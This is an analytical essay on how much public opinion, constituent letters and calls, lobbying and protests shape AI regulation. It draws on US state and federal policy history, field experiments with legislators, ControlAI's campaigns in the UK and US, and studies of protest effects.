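The data also can't show how much influence the very rich have. Someone at the 90th percentile had a household income of about $146,000 in 2012, which is closer to a successful dentist's income than to an OpenAI investor's. For AI, the most worrying figure is probably the 0.56 for interest groups, because AI companies have opposed many of the rules that rich and poor voters both say they want.

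### Slow change in the states

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) compared public opinion with law on 39 policies in all 50 US states and found that the two matched only 48% of the time. Matches were more common on issues that got more public attention. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues* updates this work with seven health and immigration policies and finds that states were more likely to bring a law into line with opinion when the majority was larger.

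Individual lawmakers' votes match majority opinion more often than the resulting laws do. Matsusaka (2025) found that state legislators voted with the majority of their district 66% of the time. Bills that never reach a vote probably explain part of the gap, because a committee chair or party leader can block a popular bill without making anyone vote against it.

Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw give the most encouraging evidence, using data from 1936 to 2014. When a state's public was more liberal than its laws would suggest, the laws tended to become more liberal over the following years, especially on social issues. The yearly changes were small but added up over decades. Much of the change came from sitting politicians adapting to voters rather than being replaced. Citizens may therefore be able to influence even a lawmaker who is in no danger of losing.

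That kind of influence could easily be too slow for AI. If the law closed 5% of its remaining distance from public opinion each year, it would take nearly 14 years to get halfway. In the three years since 2023, it would have closed about 14% of the gap, while AI systems went from writing passable essays to proving famous conjectures.

### Why salience matters more than support

A lawmaker who wants to be reelected cares less about how many voters agree with a bill than about how many would change their vote because of it. Suppose a district has 300,000 voters, of whom 80% want an AI safety law and 20% oppose it. Suppose also that 1% of the supporters would vote against a lawmaker who opposed the law, and 10% of the opponents would vote against one who backed it, perhaps because they work in the industry or think the law would let China get ahead in AI. The lawmaker would then lose 6,000 votes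 by backing the law and only 2,400 by opposing it.

| | Votes lost by opposing the law | Votes lost by backing the law | Net gain from backing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% support, 1% of supporters care enough | 2,400 | 6,000 | −3,600 |
| 90% support, 1% of supporters care enough | 2,700 | 3,000 | −300 |
| 80% support, 3% of supporters care enough | 7,200 | 6,000 | 1,200 |

In the first row, the lawmaker loses votes by supporting the law, even though four-fifths of the district wants it. If a campaign converted 30,000 opponents, the lawmaker would still be slightly better off opposing the law, but if it got 4,800 existing supporters to care about the issue, the lawmaker would be better off supporting it.

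A policy with broad public support can fail when its opponents are more likely to vote based on that issue. In 2019, the House passed a bill requiring background checks on gun buyers, which more than 90% of Democratic voters and 80% of Republican voters supported, but the Senate never voted on it. Many gun owners choose candidates based on gun control alone, while most people who favor background checks do not.

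Polls show broad support for AI regulation, but the level depends on the question. In 2023, 67% of Americans who had heard of ChatGPT told Pew they worried more that the government would do too little to regulate chatbots than that it would do too much. When Pew later asked all adults a similar question about AI in general, 58% worried more about too little regulation and 21% about too much. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The highest figure, 91%, comes from a 2026 Quinnipiac poll, but its question used the appealing word "guardrails" and didn't mention any downside. Together, the polls suggest that a solid majority wants more regulation and only a minority firmly opposes it.

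There is much less evidence on how highly voters rank AI. Before the 2024 election, Gallup asked registered voters how important 22 issues were to their vote, and AI wasn't one of them. AI has become more prominent since then, particularly after Coxon's resignation, but Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that it was rarely the headline issue in the 2026 campaign.

The usual measure of salience, which asks people to name the country's most important problem, probably understates concern about AI, because answers reflect how badly things are currently going as well as how important an issue is. Someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic in 2030 may reasonably answer "the cost of living" in 2026. But a lawmaker facing an election in 2026 has the same reason to put AI behind the cost of living.

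### Federal AI policy since 2023

Public support has not been enough to get a general AI safety law through Congress, although many AI bills have been introduced. In September 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) described dozens of bills in the House and Senate to regulate the industry or help it grow.

The public's side has had more success blocking legislation. In May 2025, the House passed by a single vote a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a five-year ban with exceptions, but Blackburn backed out the next day. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

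Public opposition probably helped defeat the ban, mainly by making it safe for Republicans to side with their governors. But voters weren't the only ones objecting. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban, as had child safety groups and musicians in Blackburn's home state who wanted to keep its law against AI imitations of their voices. The fight was close until the last day, and the vote was lopsided because senators had little reason to be on the losing side once the compromise collapsed. No one can say whether the ban would have survived if voters had been indifferent.

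Defenders of state laws also had the advantage of winning if Congress did nothing, whereas supporters of a federal safety law need it to act. In Branham and colleagues' data, 76% of the policies that all three income groups opposed failed, while only 40% of those that all three favored passed. Most of that difference comes from how hard it is to pass anything. An ordinary citizen who opposes a new federal measure therefore has much better odds than one who supports a new law, even if the same share of the public agrees with each.

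After Congress refused to preempt state AI laws, President Trump tried to do so by executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and told other agencies to look for ways to discourage them, including by withholding some federal broadband money. The order couldn't repeal any state law by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has contested every federal move toward preemption since that month. The defeat in Congress hadn't ended the push for preemption, and members of the public who had called their senators in June had no comparable vote to influence in December.

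Preemption has also returned to Congress in a more attractive form, paired with new federal rules in Obernolte and Trahan's House bill. When a draft appeared in June 2026, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Polls offer little guidance on the draft, because someone who wants AI regulated might support it for its federal rules or oppose it for preempting state laws. A lawmaker can therefore vote either way and claim to be following the public.

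Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January, but the law has not changed yet. Smith expects that the new Congress could set a federal standard and toughen oversight, but not end the patchwork of state rules.

Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that President Trump, who prefers light regulation, can veto any bill. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this as a reason to pass something modest. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a strong bill would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Republican voters' opinions on AI may therefore matter more than Democratic voters' over the next two years, even though Democrats will set the agenda in Congress.

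### California's two bills

California offers a rare comparison because the same governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one AI safety bill and signed another exactly a year later. SB 1047, which he vetoed on September 29, 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. SB 53, which he signed, is narrower and relies mainly on making companies disclose what they are doing about safety.

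Support for SB 1047 in polls depended heavily on how the bill was described. A YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project, a group that supported the bill, found 78% of US voters in favor. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, described the bill in hostile terms and found 28% in favor. The wording mattered because few respondents could have known much about the bill beforehand. Newsom could hardly have learned from these polls how many Californians would be angry about a veto, and the number was probably small.

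Majorities wanted AI regulation in both years, so the level of support can't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. The content of the bills and the reaction of elites explain it better. OpenAI, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and Newsom objected that it singled out large models when smaller ones could also be dangerous. After the veto, he asked a group of experts for advice, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, drew on their report for SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

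This fits the elite-mediated pathway, but public opinion may still have mattered. A governor with national ambitions might not have wanted to veto two popular AI bills in a row, and Wiener might not have tried again if voters had disliked the idea. Public opinion may have made some AI law likely, while companies and experts decided how strong it would be.

### What one more opinion adds

Branham and colleagues' table allows a rough upper estimate of one supporter's effect. If the policies that all income groups favored had, on average, 30 percentage points more support than the ones they all opposed, the gap would be about 80 million US adults. If opinion caused the entire 16-point difference in the chance of adoption, each additional supporter would raise the chance of a law by about 1 in 500 million.

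In the earlier example of 1,000 letters to an undecided lawmaker, each letter raised the chance of a law by 1 in 500,000, a thousand times as much as one person's opinion does. This comparison is only as good as that example's guess about the effect of a letter. An opinion probably matters far less because most opinions never reach anyone in power. A pollster who interviews 1,000 adults has about a 1 in 267,000 chance of picking any particular person. That person's answer then moves the result by a tenth of a percentage point, and nobody in Congress will notice support rising from 80% to 80.1%.

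Persuading a neighbor that AI should be regulated therefore adds almost nothing, and there's a good chance the neighbor agreed already. Persuading a supporter to vote based on the issue does more. In the district where the lawmaker lost 3,600 votes by backing the law, 237,600 supporters weren't willing to change their vote over it. If about 1 in 66 of them became willing, and the lawmaker found out, the lawmaker could back the law without expecting a net loss of votes.

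## Does contacting a lawmaker work?

The earlier example assumed that a letter raises an undecided lawmaker's support by 0.01 of a percentage point. Researchers have tested this kind of contact by randomly choosing which legislators would hear from constituents. In state legislatures, on issues that drew little public attention, the effects were much larger than that.

### Two experiments in which constituents changed votes

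Daniel Bergan ran an early experiment with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. According to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide to research on lobbying, he randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition asked its supporters to email only one group. Those legislators received about three emails each and were about 20 percentage points more likely than the others to side with the coalition on two key votes.

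*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2014) tested whether phone calls from constituents affected how Michigan's 148 state legislators voted on a bill that would have required every public school to have an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill, and offered to put them through to their legislator's office on the spot. Some legislators got no calls, and the firm aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each of the others over two weeks. Those who got calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

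Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests that state legislators hear from so few people on most issues that a handful of calls is enough. On these numbers, the first 22 calls had an average effect of 0.55 points each, more than 50 times that of a letter in the earlier example, and the next 43 had no detectable effect. This looks similar to the middle-class neighborhood's calls about a pothole, where the first few had nearly all the effect. Nobody knows how many of the 22 calls were necessary, because no group got fewer.

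Both estimates are imprecise. If half of the New Hampshire legislators would have voted the coalition's way anyway, and the two groups were the same size, the standard error is about 9 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 2 to 38 points. In Michigan, if about 80% of legislators favored the bill, the standard error is at least 6 or 7 points and the range runs from about zero to 25. (Bergan and Cole adjusted for party and voting record, which should narrow it somewhat.)

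Small experiments also tend to overestimate effects when their results are statistically significant. With a standard error of 9 points, an estimate must exceed about 18 points to be significant. If emails really moved New Hampshire legislators by 8 points, any significant gain in an experiment of that size would be more than double the true effect. The real effects are therefore probably smaller than 20 and 12 points, though still large for so little work.

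If extra calls to the same office add nothing, a campaign would gain more votes by spreading its callers across more legislators. With 1,000 callers, it could give 45 legislators 22 calls each or 15 legislators 65 calls each. If the calls raise each legislator's chance of voting the campaign's way by 12 percentage points, the campaign would gain about five votes under the first plan and fewer than two under the second. Someone who has already called may do more by persuading a friend in another district to call than by persuading a neighbor.

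### Telling legislators what their districts think

Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether legislators respond to opinion polls from their districts. In 2008, they surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session of the legislature, and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote the way their constituents wanted.

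The original analysis may have understated the effect. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2015) found signs that legislators had shared the results with colleagues who were not supposed to see them. The colleagues then changed their votes too, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Allowing for this roughly doubles the estimated total effect.

Kalla and Porter (2020) had far less success in two experiments, reported in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*. They invited 2,346 state legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on a website. Only 11% did so in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second, and those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought. In the first experiment, legislators who had seen figures for their own districts misjudged support by an average of about 18 points, the same as legislators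 who had seen nothing.

The finding about accuracy is weaker than the finding about indifference, which rests on how few legislators opened the website. Only about 22% of those who opened it in the first experiment, fewer than 60 people, answered the follow-up survey, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

The choice of issues probably accounts for much of the difference. Kalla and Porter's website covered abortion, the minimum wage, background checks for gun buyers and other issues on which most politicians settled their positions years ago. The New Mexico survey asked about a new budget question, and few legislators could have known what their voters thought of it. Until recently AI was more like the budget question, but it is becoming more like the issues on the website as the parties and their donors take sides.

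### When the messenger isn't a constituent

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures, none of which found that lobbying worked. The one most relevant to a volunteer involved a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues in a southern state. The veteran met 22 of the 24 legislators on a randomly chosen list and briefed each on four bills. Those legislators were 1.2 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bills than legislators nobody briefed, with a standard error of 2.1 points. A gain of more than about 3 points is therefore unlikely.

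In the other three experiments, professional lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators in a northern state and asked them to tweet in support of education funding. In two of these, every legislator got the request and a random group also got a one-page research report. The report didn't help, but these two experiments can't show whether the request did, because every legislator got it. The last experiment included a group that the lobbyists didn't contact, but no legislator in either group tweeted.

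| Experiment | What legislators received | Outcome | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | About three constituent emails | Votes on a bill | +20 |
| Michigan | 22 to 65 constituent calls | Vote on a bill | +12 |
| Southern state | Briefing from a citizen advocate | Cosponsorship | −1.2 |
| Northern state, 2016 | Research report from a lobbyist | Tweets | −1.4 |
| Northern state, 2017 | Research report from a lobbyist | Tweets | −0.9 |
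| Northern state, 2018 | Email from a trade association | Tweets | 0 |

These results are compatible, because the legislators in the top two rows learned that voters cared about a bill, while the others learned facts about a policy. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alan Yan in which calls from an interest group's employee had no effect on state legislators, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. The outcomes in the table also differ, since a legislator has to take a position when a bill comes to a vote but can easily ignore a request to tweet.

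The southern experiment also suggests that trust may matter. When a legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information as the veteran, those legislators became 4 points more likely to cosponsor the bills. Camp and colleagues take this as evidence that information works when it comes from a neutral source. The result is weak by itself, with a standard error of 3.1 points, but the same staffer had raised cosponsorship by about 5 points in an experiment the year before.

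Competition may be another reason for the null results. A legislator can't become 12 points more likely to vote with every group that calls, especially when the groups want opposite things. Few others were campaigning on Michigan's anti-bullying bill, whereas AI companies employ many lobbyists. Bergan expected constituents to have less influence on issues that are more publicized and polarized, so 12 points is probably too high an estimate for a major AI bill in 2026.

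In a field experiment, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff worked with the nonprofit The Future Society to email more than 7,000 state legislators about AI and track whether they clicked on links to learn more. Emails that told a story did about as well as emails that offered expert information, and both got more attention than a plainer message. This is encouraging for people who can't explain how a language model works, but a legislator who clicks on a link won't necessarily vote differently, and the emails didn't come from constituents.

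### What happens to a message in Congress

In most congressional offices, a junior staffer or intern checks that the writer lives in the district, then files the message by subject and position. The office adds up the messages, usually once a week, and may report only the most common subjects to the member. During the fight over repealing the Affordable Care Act, one office sorted writers into those who wanted to keep the law, those who thought the repeal bill didn't go far enough, and those who supported the bill. A careful three-page argument could be recorded as just one more message in one of those categories.

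Messages are therefore most useful when a staffer can tell immediately how to tally them. The script in 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, from September 2026, lists six requests, including supporting the AI Kill Switch Act, backing a ban on superintelligence, and holding hearings. 5 Calls suggests choosing up to three. If 60 people call one office and each picks one request at random, the office hears from about ten people on each, which is easier to overlook than 60 calls about the Kill Switch Act. 5 Calls also tells people who leave a voicemail to give their full street address so that the office will count the call.

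Lawmakers' staff generally report that constituents have some influence. Claypool's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* cites a survey in which 88% of congressional staffers said personalized emails influence the lawmakers they work for, though only 19% of those called the influence large. In another survey, about 70% of offices said fewer than 50 personal messages would get an undecided member to consider doing what the writers asked. Staff rate visits even more highly, with 97% saying in 2010 that a constituent's visit would have at least some influence on an undecided lawmaker.

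These surveys are good evidence about how offices handle mail, but weaker evidence about how lawmakers vote. Staffers have a reason to say their boss listens to constituents, and an office can consider a request without granting it. Politicians may also misjudge themselves. Two-thirds of the legislators who answered Kalla and Porter's follow-up survey said polling would make them more likely to follow their constituents' wishes, yet nearly nine in ten of those invited to view the polling never did.

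A friendly reply doesn't show that a letter worked either. Researchers once sent all 100 US senators letters from constituents who favored immigration and from constituents who opposed it. Senators were nearly twice as likely to mention their pro-immigration actions when replying to a supporter as to an opponent. A person who gets a warm reply to a letter about AI safety can check whether the senator has cosponsored any bills on it.

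Constituents have an advantage in getting a meeting, but donors have a larger one. In two laboratory experiments with congressional staff, being a constituent helped people get an appointment more than an association with a political action committee did. But *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) later tested real requests to 191 congressional offices. All the people seeking meetings were local donors, but only some of the requests mentioned this. Members and senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors. An ordinary citizen will usually meet a junior staffer, which can still be useful if that person writes the member's briefings.

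### Why personal letters count for more

A personal letter is evidence of how much the writer cares, because people who barely care rarely spend an evening writing one. Suppose 1,000 people in a district want AI regulated, and 100 of them would change their vote over it. If 20% of those 100 write a personal letter, but only 1% of the other 900 do, the lawmaker gets 29 letters, about 69% of them from people who would change their vote. Now suppose an advocacy group offers a one-click form email, and half of the 100 and 20% of the other 900 send it. The lawmaker gets 230 emails, but only about 22% come from people who would change their vote.

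By some estimates, form letters make up as much as 90% of legislators' mail. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that email has become so easy to send that the number of messages no longer reveals much, and that legislators now rely on whether they trust the sender. In a survey of state legislators, the number of messages had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. The larger number of calls didn't reduce support among Michigan's legislators, but a phone call takes more effort than a click, and that experiment measured a real vote rather than survey answers.

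The political scientist John Cluverius told the Public Affairs Council that messages explaining policy to legislators are a bad idea, because legislators are already surrounded by policy experts. Legislators want to know how a policy affects the writer's own life. Such a message is harder to write about AI safety than about health care, since nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. But a nurse can describe a hospital's mistakes with an AI system, and a parent can describe what a chatbot told their child. Someone worried about extinction can at least give their own reasons for worrying, rather than an advocacy group's.

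AI has made it easy to fake this kind of evidence. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to the AI-written emails only about 2 percentage points less often than to the students' emails. Current models write far better, so staff probably can't tell reliably whether a constituent wrote a letter unaided.

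If every one-click email can now look like a personal letter, a lawmaker who understands this should treat the two more alike. In the example, the share of writers whose votes are at stake would fall from 69% toward 22%. Visits, town hall questions and calls from a verified address become relatively more valuable because they still take some effort. This is a prediction from the theory, not a measured change in how Congress treats its mail. The replies in Kreps and Kriner's experiment don't show whether legislators gave either kind of email any weight.

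Using AI to check a bill number or shorten a letter doesn't weaken the letter as evidence that the writer has thought about the subject, as long as the reasons and details are their own. Using it to write 50 different letters for 50 people who haven't thought about the subject is misleading, because the letters suggest that they have.

### ControlAI's emails and briefings in the UK

ControlAI has used both letters and professional lobbying in the UK, which allows a rough comparison. From December 2024 to May 2026, it persuaded 125 lawmakers to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Of these, 93 are at Westminster and 32 are in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three staff members held at least 160 meetings for the campaign. Nearly half of the lawmakers they briefed who weren't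 already supporters went on to sign.

These figures come from lgonza and a co-author, who have ties to ControlAI and relied heavily on its data. They estimate that British supporters sent more than 10,000 emails to lawmakers and that these directly produced 5 to 10 signatures. That is 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature, or about 170 to 330 hours of supporters' time if each email took ten minutes. Three people working 160 hours a month for 16 months would put in about 7,700 hours, or roughly 60 hours per signature.

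The comparison depends heavily on what it counts:

| Hours counted | Hours per signature |
|---|---|
| Emails at ten minutes each | 170 to 330 |
| Emails at two minutes each | 33 to 67 |
| The three UK advisers' time | About 60 |
| All 9 to 15 of ControlAI's staff | 180 to 310 |

If most supporters lightly edited a prepared message, two minutes may be a better estimate, and email looks about as efficient as briefing. The last row overstates what UK briefings required, since other staff also worked on publicity and in other countries. But some of their work built the mailing list and probably made lawmakers more willing to listen. Briefings still won over 90% of the signatures, and three advisers probably couldn't have won as many by spending their time on more mass emails.

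Per lawmaker, the emails were much less effective than the calls in Michigan. Spread evenly over the 650 members of the House of Commons, 10,000 emails would be about 15 each, yet they changed the position of only about 1% of members. A lawmaker can leave a statement unsigned without anyone noticing, and signing a statement about extinction takes more political courage than supporting a bill against bullying. The estimate also leaves out indirect effects. If a member read 15 emails, agreed to a briefing and then signed, the signature would count as an effect of the briefing.

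Letters have accomplished more in larger campaigns. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, launched in 2005, got around 200,000 people to write to their members of Parliament about climate change, and 412 members signed a motion supporting its proposed law, about one for every 490 writers. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The letters don't deserve all the credit, because Friends of the Earth also had well over 100 staff, a coalition of more than 100 organizations and a public that already accepted the problem. ControlAI's 10,000 emails didn't have advantages on that scale, so they were far from a full test of mass letter-writing.

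ControlAI's signatures have not produced a law either. The House of Lords has debated superintelligence twice. In March 2026, a supporter in the Commons proposed an amendment to let the government shut down AI systems or data centers in an emergency. Eleven members cosponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by May. The signatories have committed to the general idea of binding regulation, but many would probably disagree about what the rules should be.

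### Messages to Congress about AI

The American numbers are much larger. By mid-2026, ControlAI had helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages urging elected officials to support a ban on developing superintelligence, and had briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff. If all the messages had gone to Congress and been divided evenly, each of its 535 members would have received about 360. Many offices say far fewer, about 50, would get an undecided member to consider a request.

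The messages come from a much smaller number of people. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that about 30,000 people had sent 160,000 messages in the US and UK by January, or more than five each. Americans have two senators and a representative, so one visit to the website can produce three messages. At the same rate, 195,000 messages would come from about 37,000 people, or an average of 84 per congressional district. Many offices would notice 84 personal letters in one week but would not notice 84 form emails spread over a year.

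Petitions have the same problem with repeated names and low effort, though they can help a campaign grow. In an experiment with 400 petitions on Change.org, visitors were somewhat more likely to sign when they saw more existing signatures. Organizers can also get more people to write letters by asking them directly. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, tested mass emails on 119,362 supporters of an anti-Brexit group in the UK and found that the emails affected how many people wrote to their member of Parliament.

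There is little evidence yet that messages to Congress about AI have changed votes. ControlAI's American total is a count of messages sent, so it doesn't show whether they persuaded any lawmakers. The effect has been harder to isolate since September, because calls and emails reached Congress at the same time as Coxon's resignation, news of AI security incidents and an election campaign. A group could learn much more by randomly choosing which undecided members its supporters contact first, as Bergan did in New Hampshire.

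### When a letter is worth most

The best lawmaker to contact is one who hasn't decided. Suppose letters raise the odds of support by half. A 50% chance of backing a bill would rise to 60%, but a 2% chance would rise only to about 3%. Letters therefore have more effect before a member announces a position than just before a vote, when changing sides would be embarrassing.

The evidence doesn't strongly support the advice, common in campaign guides, to concentrate on members in close races. Michigan legislators in competitive districts responded to calls about as much as those in safe ones, and Matsusaka found no reliable link between competitive elections and how often state legislators vote with their districts. Writing to a representative in a safe seat therefore isn't necessarily pointless.

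District size probably matters more. New Hampshire's lower house has about one member for every 3,500 residents, Michigan's has one for every 90,000, and the US House has one for every 760,000. Ten letters about an AI bill might be the most a New Hampshire legislator gets on any subject that week, but they would be a small part of one morning's mail for a member of Congress.

This advantage is greater when the issue is new and the request is specific. An Australian campaigner reported that about 15 emails and two meetings, roughly four hours' work, might have led Parliament to discuss setting up an AI safety institute. One person's account is weak evidence, but the request was clear and probably few others were making it.

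A rough calculation shows how much the choice of lawmaker could matter. If the true effect in Michigan was 6 percentage points rather than 12, each of the first 22 contacts added about 0.27 points. If a state legislator has a 1 in 300 chance of deciding whether an AI bill becomes law, one early letter then raises the chance of the law by about 1 in 110,000. If a letter to a member of the US House adds 0.01 points, and that member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding a federal bill, the letter raises the chance of that law by 1 in 10 million. The state letter would do more good unless the federal law were about 90 times as useful, or Congress preempted the state law.

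## Do protests and boycotts change decisions?

Researchers can randomly choose which legislators get phone calls, but not which towns hold protests. People protest where many already care about a cause, and politicians in those places may be moving toward it anyway.

Researchers can use the weather to get around this problem. Some people who would have marched stay home when it rains, and whether it rains on a particular day has nothing to do with local politics.

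### Rain at the Tea Party rallies

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used this idea to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its first big national rallies on April 15, 2009, the day US tax returns were due. The study compared counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with those that didn't, allowing for how often each county gets rain in April. The two sets of counties had voted similarly in 2008.

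Rain roughly halved attendance at the protests. Dry weather raised the share of the population protesting by 0.082 percentage points, and in the November 2010 elections, the share voting for Republican House candidates was 1.04 points higher in dry counties than in wet ones. That works out to 12 or 13 extra Republican votes for each extra protester.

In 2010, members of Congress from dry districts also cast about one more conservative vote out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union, an advocacy group, scored that year. Democrats from dry districts were about 9 points more likely to retire before the election. These are effects of a dry day on a whole district, so they don't show what one protester achieved.

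The 2009 Tea Party rallies seem to have worked partly by building local groups. Every 11 extra protesters led to about one extra Tea Party organizer in the county, and every 10 led to about 8 more people at the 2010 rallies.

### How far to trust the weather

The estimate of 12 votes assumes that rain affected the election only by keeping people away from the rallies. Madestam and colleagues admit that rain may also make attendees less enthusiastic or newspapers less likely to cover the event. If so, some of the 12 votes came from livelier rallies or more coverage rather than from the extra protesters.

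Attendance figures are another weak point. The estimate uses the average of three sources, which often disagreed. Using the highest figure for each rally instead roughly doubles the estimated number of people kept away by rain and lowers the estimated effect to about six votes per protester.

Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, objects to studies that use weather as a natural experiment. Researchers have used it to study many different causes, each time assuming that weather affected the outcome only through the cause they were studying, and these assumptions can't all be right. Mellon reviewed 289 studies, listed 194 ways the assumption might fail, and calculated that weather's other effects could often be large enough to overturn published results.

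To check whether rain affects voting in general, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis using rain on 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, when there were no Tea Party rallies. Most of those days showed smaller effects on the Republican vote, but about 9% showed an effect at least as large as the rally day's, in either direction. The rallies probably won votes, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's main results suggest. The test also can't show whether dry weather helped by making the rallies bigger or more cheerful.

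*Do Protests Work?*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this study with other natural experiments. One found that the 2017 Women's March won about three extra votes per protester for women candidates. Rain didn't predict attendance, so the researchers used a statistical procedure to pick other weather measures that did. A study of the first Earth Day, in 1970, found more birth defects in the 1980s in places where it had rained that day, perhaps because smaller demonstrations led to weaker pollution control. But only one of the five pollutants it examined changed clearly. A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed its own check, because weather in six of nine comparison periods also seemed to predict the vote.

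The reviewer, who discloses a donation to PauseAI US, is 90% confident that protests work in some contexts. That seems reasonable, but these studies all cover movements that became famous, and researchers have little reason to study protests that led nowhere.

### Most recent US protests changed little

Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, largely avoided this problem by using data on nearly every US protest from 2017 to 2022. They identified 14 waves of protest, on subjects including guns, immigration and the environment, and tracked opinion, voting and legislation before and after each. The protests produced a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on these outcomes.

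The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after the police killing of George Floyd, which increased both support for the Democratic Party and legislative activity on race. Gethin and Pons suggest that these protests worked because they were more disruptive than an orderly march. But they also drew at least 15 million participants, by some estimates, and followed a killing that millions of people had watched on video, so disruption may not be the reason they worked.

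Evidence from individual states is a little more encouraging. *Protest and State Policy Agendas* finds that after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, states were more likely to advance and pass gun control laws when people had marched for them. But legislators in states where many people march for gun control probably already favor it.

The Tea Party may have done better than most later movements because it was new. Its first rallies created local groups that kept working until the election, whereas most later protests were about issues on which Americans had long ago taken sides. AI is also a relatively new issue, but protests about it are far smaller. The Tea Party held rallies in 542 counties on the same day, averaging 815 people each, while PauseAI has drawn a crowd of about that size once.

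### What impresses politicians

The political scientists Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested which features of a protest persuade lawmakers. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), they showed Belgian politicians television news reports of a demonstration, edited to vary how numerous, united, committed and respectable the protesters seemed. Numbers and unity had the most effect. When the protesters seemed more numerous or more united, politicians considered the issue more important, moved closer to the protesters' position and said they were more likely to act. The politicians were responding to a news clip, so the effect on real votes is probably smaller.

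AI campaigners may have to choose between drawing a larger crowd and uniting behind a clear demand. PauseAI marches for a moratorium on the most advanced systems. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the call for a London march on December 5, 2026, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft, data centers and harm to marginalized groups. It invites people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student sections. The longer list gives more people a reason to come, but a minister may not be able to tell what the marchers want.

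### Violence and radical groups

Disruption can attract attention to a small group, but the attention isn't always favorable. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) studied Black protests in the 1960s. Nonviolent protests, especially ones that police or vigilantes attacked, brought favorable coverage, and the Democratic share of the presidential vote was 1.6% to 2.5% higher in nearby counties. When protesters were violent, coverage turned to the need for order. Wasow estimates that violent protests in 1968 moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans and may have decided the election.

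Only the estimate for violent protests uses rainfall to test for causation, so the link between nonviolent protests and Democratic votes may not be causal. The political scientist Ryan Enos warns in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest and happened when racial tension was near its peak. Still, Gethin and Pons also found that protests generally caused no backlash unless they became violent, so a peaceful AI march probably won't do much harm, though it may achieve nothing.

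Tactics such as blocking roads are harder to judge. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff in which extreme tactics made people identify less with a cause. But *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found that people supported a moderate group more when a separate group in the same movement used radical tactics, probably because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison.

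In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave 485 people in the UK and 455 in the US fake newspaper articles about environmental protests. In the first experiment, the presence of a radical group raised support for the moderates. In the second, it lowered support for the radicals instead. There is also some evidence from a real protest. After Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022, people who became more aware of the group also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group.

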